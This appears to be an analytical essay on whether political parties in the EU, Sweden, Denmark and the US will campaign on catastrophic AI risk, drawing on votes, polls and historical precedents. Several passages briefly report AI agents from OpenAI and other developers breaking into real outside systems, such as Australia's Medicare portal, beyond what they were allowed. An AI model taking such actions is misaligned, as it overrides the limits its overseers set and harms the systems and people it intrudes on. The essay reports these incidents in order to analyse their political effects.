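| Netherlands | About 0.7 percent | 4 or 5 of 150 |
| Denmark | 2 percent | About 5 of 179 |
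| Sweden | 4 percent | None |
| Germany | 5 percent | None |
| United States (House) | The most votes in a district | Almost certainly none |

Small parties have entered national parliaments with about 2 percent of the vote. The Dutch Party for the Animals did so in 2006 with 1.8 percent and still holds seats. In Denmark, the Citizens' Party cleared the threshold in March 2026 with 2.13 percent.

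In Meguid's terms, once a small party starts taking votes, a large one has to dismiss, accommodate or oppose it. A small party can force this choice without winning seats if the election is close. In Sweden's election of September 13, 2026, the two blocs finished 0.8 points apart. A new party that took 1 percent of the vote, all of it from the winning bloc, could have put the other bloc ahead.

Under proportional representation, a small party worried about AI risk can join a coalition in exchange for a law or a ministry. Its larger partner can agree without mentioning the subject in its own campaign. Systems with many parties therefore make it more likely that some party will adopt AI risk, but not necessarily a major one. American voters with the same worry have to work through a primary, because voting for a third party mostly helps the major candidate they like less. That route is harder,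 but it leads directly to a major party's nomination.

### Parties founded on AI

Sweden had a party devoted to AI risk in 2026. RegleraAI.nu, whose name means "regulate AI now", warned on its website that the election could be the country's last. It wanted Sweden to press the United States and China for an international agreement that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of more capable systems. It also wanted a national AI safety institute. The founder, Axel Wennström, is an AI safety engineer in San Francisco. The other leaders were Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer.

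RegleraAI.nu had no measurable effect on the result. The eight parties in parliament took 98.4 percent of the vote, and all the others combined took 1.6 percent. Swedish voters pick a separate ballot paper for each party, and RegleraAI.nu was still asking volunteers to help distribute its ballot papers. The timing was also unlucky, since Amodei published his call for a slowdown the day before the election.

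An earlier Swedish party based on a technology issue did better for a while. The Pirate Party, which wanted looser copyright law and more online privacy, won 7.1 percent in the European election of June 2009, weeks after a court convicted the people behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. It got 0.65 percent in the national election a year later. Voters may feel freer to experiment in European elections because those elections don't choose a government. The next ones are due in 2029.

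Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022 and sometimes called the first AI party, had nothing to do with AI risk. Fortune (2022) described it as the project of an artist collective and a nonprofit, with policies generated by a chatbot called Leader Lars. In October it had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed to stand in that year's election, according to Dataconomy (2022).

In the United States, an AI safety party has got no further than an online proposal. Kuperman (2025) published *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where readers voted it down to a score of minus 3. If even that audience wasn't interested, AI risk is unlikely to enter American elections through a third party.

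### How the AI Act passed

The European Parliament has about 720 members (MEPs), who sit in groups of like-minded national parties. The largest is the center-right European People's Party (EPP), followed by the center-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Renew Europe is liberal, and the Greens and the Left are to the left of the S&D. Three groups are to the right of the EPP: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe, and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The European Commission proposes laws, and Parliament shares lawmaking with the Council, which represents national governments.

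The AI Act contains the EU's main policy on AI risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice, which lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the systemic risks.

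The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, hardly dealt with general-purpose models. Parliament added duties for their developers after ChatGPT appeared, and adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The main dispute that day was over facial recognition. Parliament rejected EPP amendments that would have let police use it live in public places in some cases, such as searches for missing children. That dispute was about privacy and security, and the duties on general-purpose models caused no comparable one.

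National governments fought much harder over the models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany Aleph Alpha, start-ups they hoped would compete with American companies. Parliament's negotiators held out and won binding rules, though lighter than they had wanted.

MEPs approved the final text of the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens had fewer than 500 members between them, so some of the support came from outside those four groups. With such broad agreement, no group could claim to have won the rules on frontier AI over the others' resistance.

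### The vote to delay it

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package, known as the AI omnibus, to simplify the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. It also came to include a ban on "nudifier" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

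The final vote on June 16 was much less united, with 423 in favor, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The counts below come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and most of the reasons come from Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Its view of the package |
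|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 | Supported it, and one of its members led the negotiations |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 | Accepted it but opposed further deregulation |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 | Not enough simplification |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 | Not enough simplification |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 | Not enough simplification |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 | No need to reopen the Act, but welcomed the nudifier ban |
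| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | No need to reopen the Act, but welcomed the nudifier ban |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 | Not enough simplification |

Most of the abstentions came from members on the right who wanted to weaken the Act further, while most votes against came from the Left, which wanted to keep it as it was. The Greens complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but most of them voted yes. The nudifier ban gave them one reason to do so. They may also have feared a worse law, because the EPP and the three groups to its right have enough seats to pass one together.

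In *AI in party competition*, Koenig (2025) asked whether AI fits existing lines of political conflict. On the omnibus it fit them well, with the right arguing for competitiveness and the left for rights and protection, as they do on many other subjects. The groups did not cite catastrophic harm among their reasons. But the delay concerned high-risk systems, so the vote reveals little about the groups' positions on frontier models.

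### Who talks about catastrophe

In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) reported that a debate on October 22, 2026 showed broad support for international cooperation, including with the United States and China. The debate also included several comparisons with nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" modeled on arms control. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and compulsory testing before AI systems go on the market.

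Voss's position is stricter than that of many politicians to the EPP's left. But in the same debate, Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who had helped lead the omnibus negotiations, said Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" for demanding more regulation while European developers were falling behind. The EPP, the largest group in Parliament, therefore has no single position on AI risk that voters could learn.

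The Socialists and Democrats' *S&Ds on AI governance* (2026), issued the same day, opened with the OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal, but then turned to inequality, people's rights and the power of large technology companies. It described the AI Act as a promise to protect rights. This is close to the American populists' approach. A voter who heard the statement would learn that the S&D opposes technology companies, but not that it worries about losing control of AI.

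Much of the argument within the EU was about who pays for ordinary harm. The Commission had withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation, and blamed reluctant national governments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the groups supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were split over reviving it. Liability could make a frontier developer more careful, but it compensates people after the damage, which is not much use in a catastrophe.

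On November 12, Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, to call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) described a resolution mostly about how EU institutions and public administration should use AI. Such resolutions aren't binding, so members could support the idea of a treaty without committing to one.

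### What parties promised voters

Two studies of party programs from before the events of 2026 found little about AI. *AI Governance in the Spotlight* examined every party's program for the 2023 Dutch election and found that most put little emphasis on AI. It argues that parties feel more urgency to develop concrete policies once a subject is part of public debate. *New Issue, Old Topics* examined the 2024 European elections, using programs from the main European parties and from national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, along with interviews with MEPs. It found that AI was not a prominent campaign issue either.

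The subject appeared in some programs, usually as an industrial issue. Bird & Bird's *European Political Parties set out their digital priorities for 2024-2029* reports that the EPP's 2024 program stressed innovation in response to technological advances in China and the United States.

Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden have all held national elections since then, and no large party appears to have made preventing an AI catastrophe a main promise in any of them. In their April 2025 coalition agreement, Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats treated AI mainly as an industrial opportunity and promised a computing center with 100,000 AI chips. RegleraAI.nu wrote on its website that it wondered why nobody in Sweden was talking about the danger.

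These elections are weak evidence about what parties would do now. The German, Dutch and Danish votes came before the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the Swedish campaign ended before Amodei's essay could affect it. The first large test will be the French presidential election in April 2027, though France elects its president in two rounds rather than by proportional representation.

### Why the Greens haven't claimed it

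Green parties seem the most likely to take up AI risk. They have long argued for precaution with new technologies, and the German Greens grew partly out of protests against nuclear missiles in the early 1980s. They also have experience winning votes by campaigning on experts' warnings.

Greens disagree about how much to restrain AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) used language models to sort 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. In speeches on AI and work, Greens leaned toward seeing AI as a threat but were evenly divided between regulating it and promoting its use. The radical left most clearly favored restriction. Conservatives, liberals and the radical right mostly wanted to speed up adoption, even though other research has found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support the radical right.

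The study covers jobs, which are part of the AI backlash, so it can't show what Greens think about loss of control. Chueri and Törnberg say that some Greens welcome technology when it serves environmental or social goals, which suggests that Green parties would have to settle an internal argument before campaigning on AI in any form. Even in 2026, speeches on AI and work made up less than 1 percent of the total, so parties of every kind were still saying little about the subject.

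Holding office makes parties friendlier to AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, after allowing for party family and country. In 2023, for example, Germany's economy ministry, run by the Green politician Robert Habeck, helped shape the German position against binding duties for general-purpose models. Greens in the European Parliament were defending those duties at the time.

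Many Greens also distrust the people giving the warning. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, told Parliament in October that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay. Geese wasn't dismissing the danger, but wanted laws in place of companies' promises. Still, for a party that already campaigns against large technology companies, their power is a much more familiar target than a catastrophe those companies predict. Greens also need a new issue less than a new party does, since voters already link them strongly with the environment.

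### Why leaders talk about competitiveness

Von der Leyen, who belongs to the EPP, has gone further on AI risk than most European leaders. On September 16, four days after Amodei's essay, she called in her annual State of the Union speech for Europe to "pace the frontier". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts. The Commission also promises to work with other countries on testing models and on early warning.

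The same document promises initiatives to spread industrial AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defense and space. In the *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen called reviving the economy "our number one priority" and complained of high energy prices and a trade deficit with China of €1 billion a day. Leaders who are judged on jobs and energy bills will ask first what AI can do for growth.

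European parties have more control over AI adoption than over frontier development. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that MEPs had a mixed response to von der Leyen's plan, with skeptics pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe. Von der Leyen argued that Europe could get the most value from frontier AI without building it (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). A year earlier, the Commission had called European AI essential to the continent's independence.

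Britain's business secretary made a similar argument against a British law. It is weaker for the EU, because the AI Act covers any model offered there and few developers would want to give up a market of about 450 million people. But a European politician who promised to prevent an AI catastrophe would still depend on decisions made in California, Washington and Beijing, whereas a government can keep a promise to build a data center or cut paperwork by itself.

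## What would move a party to campaign on AI risk

No major party in the United States, Britain or the European Union has campaigned on AI risk. Four things could change that in the United States before November 2028: a disaster, a primary in which a candidate gains by taking up the issue, a demand from a group the party depends on, or a rival party's commitment to the AI industry. Similar pressures have moved parties on earlier issues, though the parties often benefited less than their supporters hoped.

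### A disaster

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill cleanups. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. In a later paper, Birkland explains that focusing events give more effective arguments to people who already want a new policy.

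A disaster can change the law without giving any party a signature issue. After the Exxon Valdez spill, nobody in either house voted against the final version of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, so neither party could run on having passed it.

The Fukushima accident in Japan helped a party in Germany, at least for a while. The German Greens had opposed nuclear power since their founding in 1980, and in 2002 they and the Social Democrats passed a law to phase it out. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right government amended the law to let reactors run about 12 years longer on average. Three days after the tsunami hit the Fukushima plant on March 11, 2011, Merkel suspended the extension. On March 27 the Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, and they went on to lead its government.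 In June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022.

Merkel's reversal left the Greens with nothing to oppose, and they voted for the new law. In the 2013 national election they won 8.4 percent, less than in 2009, while the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won 41.5 percent. An unpopular tax plan also hurt the Greens that year, but Merkel's reversal was accommodation in Meguid's sense, and it worked because she moved within days. The same accident had little effect on party politics in Britain, where the government went ahead with plans for new reactors. Germany had a party and a mass movement that had argued against nuclear power for three decades, and neither American party has prepared anything similar on AI risk.

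The AI incidents of 2026 were much less visible than an oil spill or a nuclear accident.

| Event | Damage people could see | When the public found out | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none outside the plant | The same day | Less concrete than after Exxon Valdez |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Oil-covered beaches and dead wildlife | Within a day | A law with support from both parties |
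| Fukushima, 2011 | Explosions on television, mass evacuation | Within hours | In Germany, a nuclear exit that nearly all parties backed |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Minor direct effects | September | Plans for tighter AI rules in Australia |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | None for most people | When OpenAI announced them | Calls for laws, then a voluntary accord |

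Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November that nobody had told the Australian government about the Medicare portal breach until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

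None of these incidents had a victim whom a candidate could feature in an ad. The public also learned about them from companies and officials after they were over, which gave the companies time to prepare an explanation. Many people probably saw them as ordinary hacking. In Navigator Research's October survey, the most common worry about AI was its use by bad actors for things like cyberattacks, which concerned 75 percent of respondents. A politician who cites such an incident as evidence of AI risk has to explain why it matters that no human hacker was in charge.

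Trump's White House, like Merkel, responded quickly, though with much weaker measures. It followed the September accord with a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on an incident-reporting system (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If these measures continue, they will give Republicans a response when Democrats accuse them of doing nothing.

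Public alarm also faded quickly. AI's net favorability, the share of people who view it favorably minus the share who don't, rose from minus 9 in Navigator Research's September survey to plus 1 in early October. It rose by 22 points among men aged 55 and over and by 16 among Republicans. Americans seem to have become less alarmed even though 83 percent of them were still hearing news about AI. The same share were unfamiliar with Amodei, who had given the most prominent warning.

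The timing of a disaster would matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose an incident raised the share of voters who call AI the country's most important problem from 3 to 12 percent, and half of the increase disappeared every two months. If the incident happened in early January 2028, only 0.3 points would be left by the November election. If it happened in early September, 4.5 points would be left.

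Congressional hearings could slow the decline by putting old incidents back in the news. Irwin and colleagues think investigations of how AI companies responded to the break-ins are imminent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who joked on election night that the subpoenas would need "new forests" for their paper. But the promised investigations it lists also cover Nvidia, data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk, so AI risk will have to compete for the committees' time.

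More incidents are likely, given how fast the technology is advancing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. If the share of people who name AI as the country's top problem passed 10 percent after the next serious incident and was still that high three months later, party leaders would have good reason to keep talking about AI risk after the news coverage ended.

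### A presidential primary

Candidates in a party primary agree on most issues, so they need ways to stand out. A candidate who takes up a neglected issue and gains support puts pressure on the others to copy the position. The party can then adopt it even if that candidate loses.

Bernie Sanders built support among Democratic senators for a single national health insurance program. His 2013 bill to create one had no co-sponsors in the Senate. He won about 43 percent of the vote in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and his 2017 version had 16 co-sponsors, including four senators who ran for president in 2020. But Joe Biden, who opposed the idea, won the nomination that year, and the party's platform left it out.

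Jay Inslee, then governor of Washington, made climate change the center of his presidential campaign in 2019. He dropped out that August with about 1 percent in the polls. Within two weeks Elizabeth Warren had adopted much of his clean energy plan, and Biden's plan became considerably more ambitious in 2020. Inslee influenced the party despite his low support because Democrats already cared about climate change and active groups were pressing every candidate on it. A candidate who polled at 1 percent campaigning on AI risk would have neither a party that already cared about the issue nor active groups pressing the other candidates on it.

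The closest precedent on AI is the campaign of Andrew Yang, who warned in the same race that automation would eliminate millions of jobs and proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. Yang outlasted several senators and governors but withdrew after the New Hampshire primary. His campaign showed that an unknown candidate could get attention by talking about AI, but he focused on its effect on jobs.

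The Democratic field has room for a candidate to campaign on AI risk in 2028. Axios reported in August that some Democratic strategists feared the party would be unprepared on AI in that election. No sitting president or vice president will be in the primary, which Lehane calls the first truly wide-open Democratic one since 1992, though the 2004 nomination was also open. In Lehane's own polling, voters preferred a candidate who leads the party on AI policy to one who follows it, by 25 points. But "leading" sounds attractive in any survey question, and Lehane's employer would welcome only some kinds of leadership on AI.

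A candidate with a small following will find it hard to win Democratic delegates, because the party normally awards them only to candidates who get at least 15 percent of the vote in a state or district. Even if voters who care most about AI risk made up 10 percent of the primary electorate and all backed one candidate, that candidate would still need another 5 percent of the vote from people with other priorities.

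A Republican could run against AI as Trump ran against free trade, a comparison Fortune (2025) drew. Experts promised that trade would bring long-run benefits, but millions of voters felt they had lost out, and the disruption helped bring Trump to power. The parallel works better for AI layoffs than for AI catastrophe, since people voted against trade after factories had closed, not when closures were only predicted.

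Primary debates will provide the first good evidence. Democrats began theirs for the 2020 election in June 2019, and a similar calendar would put the first debates for 2028 in mid-2027. General statements of concern about AI from every candidate will mean little, but if two leading contenders argue over whose limits on frontier AI are strong enough, it will mean that both expect to gain votes from the subject.

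### A group the party depends on

An organized group can make a party act by refusing to endorse, fund or work for candidates who don't meet its demand. Pro-life groups did this to Republicans, and environmentalists did the same to Democrats. The threat works only if the party needs the group and the group is willing to carry it out.

Four kinds of groups might make AI risk a condition of their support. The judgments in the table are rough.

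| Group | What it can withhold | What it mostly wants on AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Endorsements, money, volunteers | Job protection | Some members build data centers |
| Parents | Votes and moving personal stories | Safer chatbots, fewer phones in schools | Members in both parties |
| Churches | Moral authority, existing local networks | Human dignity, protection of children | Members in both parties |
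| AI workers | Expert testimony, donations, their labor | Slower and safer development | Very few votes |

Unions have the most leverage over Democrats, and they could combine their members' main concern, jobs, with AI risk. In an October poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A union could ask for both by demanding that no company replace its staff with systems that nobody can reliably control. But the union would probably still endorse a candidate who offered only the job protections.

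Parents' groups can be very effective without attaching themselves to a party. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter. Four years later Congress passed a law pressing the states to raise the drinking age to 21, and Ronald Reagan signed it. Neither party became known for the issue. Parents who campaign on chatbots could succeed in a similar way, though laws on chatbots would do little about the risk of losing control of AI.

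AI workers are the only one of these groups whose main demand is already about AI risk. They are too few to swing an election, but some are becoming rich enough to matter as donors. Hashim and colleagues reported that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Employees of newly public companies can usually sell their shares after some months, which should let many of them give large sums before the 2028 primaries. But their stock also gives them a reason to want AI companies to keep growing, and politicians who dislike AI money may refuse their donations.

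The wider movement against AI includes supporters of both parties, which makes it harder for them to threaten either one. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the strange alliances that the AI backlash has produced. Sanders and Bannon can support the same ban on superintelligence, but if a Republican opposes it, Bannon's listeners are still unlikely to help a Democrat win.

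Large unions and advocacy groups send candidates questionnaires before deciding whom to endorse. It would be significant if one asked in 2027 about binding rules for frontier AI, and much more significant if it then refused to endorse an otherwise friendly candidate because of the answer.

### A rival tied to the industry

A party can gain an issue because its rival takes an unpopular position on it. In May 2017 House Republicans voted to repeal much of Barack Obama's health care law. Democrats attacked that vote throughout the 2018 midterm campaign, and health care appeared in roughly half of their ads for Congress. They gained about 40 House seats. Democrats already had the stronger reputation on health care, so the vote only reinforced it, but it gave their candidates a simple message about something their opponents had done.

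Trump's support for the AI industry could give Democrats a similar opening. In the September poll *Trump and AI*, 76 percent of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation, while 55 percent thought Trump put innovation first. Only 13 percent thought he put safety first. Among independents, both figures were higher, with 77 percent preferring safety and 60 percent thinking Trump preferred innovation. Republicans were less critical, with only 42 percent saying he put innovation first and 42 percent having no opinion on how he was handling AI policy.

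This has hurt Trump more than it has helped Democrats. The Associated Press reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the October AP-NORC poll, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. Rishi Bharwani, the US director of Reset Tech, told Mills and Curi that AI had been a "jump ball" for the parties and that Democrats were now taking a meaningful advantage. The AP-NORC result suggests most voters hadn't noticed this advantage. Bharwani was also describing a lead on AI in general, which Democrats had built mainly on the issue of data centers.

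Many Republicans are trying to avoid the unpopular side of the issue. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centers. Democrats can't easily call Republicans the party of the AI industry when both parties make that accusation.

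A recorded vote, especially the first one on a frontier safety bill in the new House, would make the difference between the parties clearer. If nearly all Republicans opposed the bill, Democrats would have a contrast on AI risk itself, as they did on health care in 2017, but most of that contrast would disappear if a third of Republicans voted for it.

### What would keep AI risk out of the campaign

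A bipartisan law would weaken AI risk as a campaign issue, and one could pass soon. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in early 2027 that sets safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Lau and colleagues put Democrats at 56 Senate seats, only four short of 60. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill because the midterm defeat could lead him to distrust the advisers who had argued against regulation, and because AI companies have begun to soften their opposition. Hashim admits that nothing about Trump is certain, and Trump insisted in September that AI needs no guardrail but a strong president, which makes the prediction look optimistic.

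Some Democrats had feared an earlier and weaker law. Hashim and Irwin reported that these Democrats expected Republicans to try to push through their own bill between the election and January. One possibility was a bill that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on, but it seemed far from a deal.

A bipartisan law might not end the argument permanently. Nixon and a Democratic Congress passed major environmental laws in the early 1970s, and the parties still divided over the environment later. The parties could also disagree about whether officials were enforcing an AI law properly. States may keep adding their own rules. Hashim and colleagues, for example, describe California proposing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. But a disagreement about enforcement would be much harder to explain in an ad than a complete absence of federal rules.

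Visible benefits could also make voters less receptive to warnings. Navigator Research found that 56 percent of Americans used AI every week in October, up 7 points since December 2025, and that about two thirds found its potential for medical advances appealing. Lehane notes that regular users tend to trust AI more than other people do and expects this to change the politics of 2028. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the pattern doesn't show that using AI builds trust. People can also use AI regularly and still want strict rules for it, as they do with cars. Still, a new cancer drug developed with AI would give candidates who favor rapid AI development a specific benefit to cite.

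A recession would draw attention away from most other subjects. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment." Many people expect the dangers of AI, like those of climate change, to come later, so a recession would probably reduce interest in AI risk too. If falling AI investment caused the recession, AI would stay in the news, but the coverage would mainly be about lost savings, layoffs and bailouts.

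The most likely obstacle to a campaign on AI risk is a campaign about data centers and jobs, because Democrats have already run one and won in a landslide. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or their most important issue. Politicians can also deliver results on it before 2028, and a governor can show voters a project that the state stopped. New York had passed a moratorium by late October, the only state to do so by then, according to Mills and Curi. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary bans that might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity, Hashim reports. A candidate who wants to talk about AI risk would have to persuade campaign staff to spend less time on data centers and jobs.

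### Polls and forecasts for 2028

Transformer, an AI policy publication, commissioned a poll on 2028 and found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to its writers Hashim and colleagues. In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, describes a poll in which 81 percent of respondents called it essential or important that presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

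In Lehane's polling, 66 percent supported continued AI development, including 53 percent who wanted stronger safeguards and oversight, while 24 percent favored a pause. These results may be compatible with the demand for a slowdown, because many of the 53 percent might support a slower pace, short of a pause, if a pollster offered it. A nominee would therefore be safer promising compulsory testing than a halt. A candidate could satisfy most of the 81 percent in Harbath's poll with a plan for jobs, without promising even compulsory testing.

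Forecasts of an "AI election" are also mostly about AI in general. Lehane is certain that AI will be the number-one issue in 2028. Hashim, whose publication has produced a series on the subject, argues that ignoring AI is dangerous for candidates. Both work full time on AI, so they may overestimate how much other people will care about it. Hashim's prediction of a strong law in early 2027 is more useful because anyone can check it within months.

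Prices on betting markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket show who traders expect to win the 2028 nominations, but not what the winners will campaign on. A market on AI risk would need a question with a clear answer, such as whether the Democratic platform will promise mandatory outside audits of frontier AI. That question would address only the easiest of the five tests, but the market's price would show how traders' expectations changed after an incident, a primary debate or a veto.
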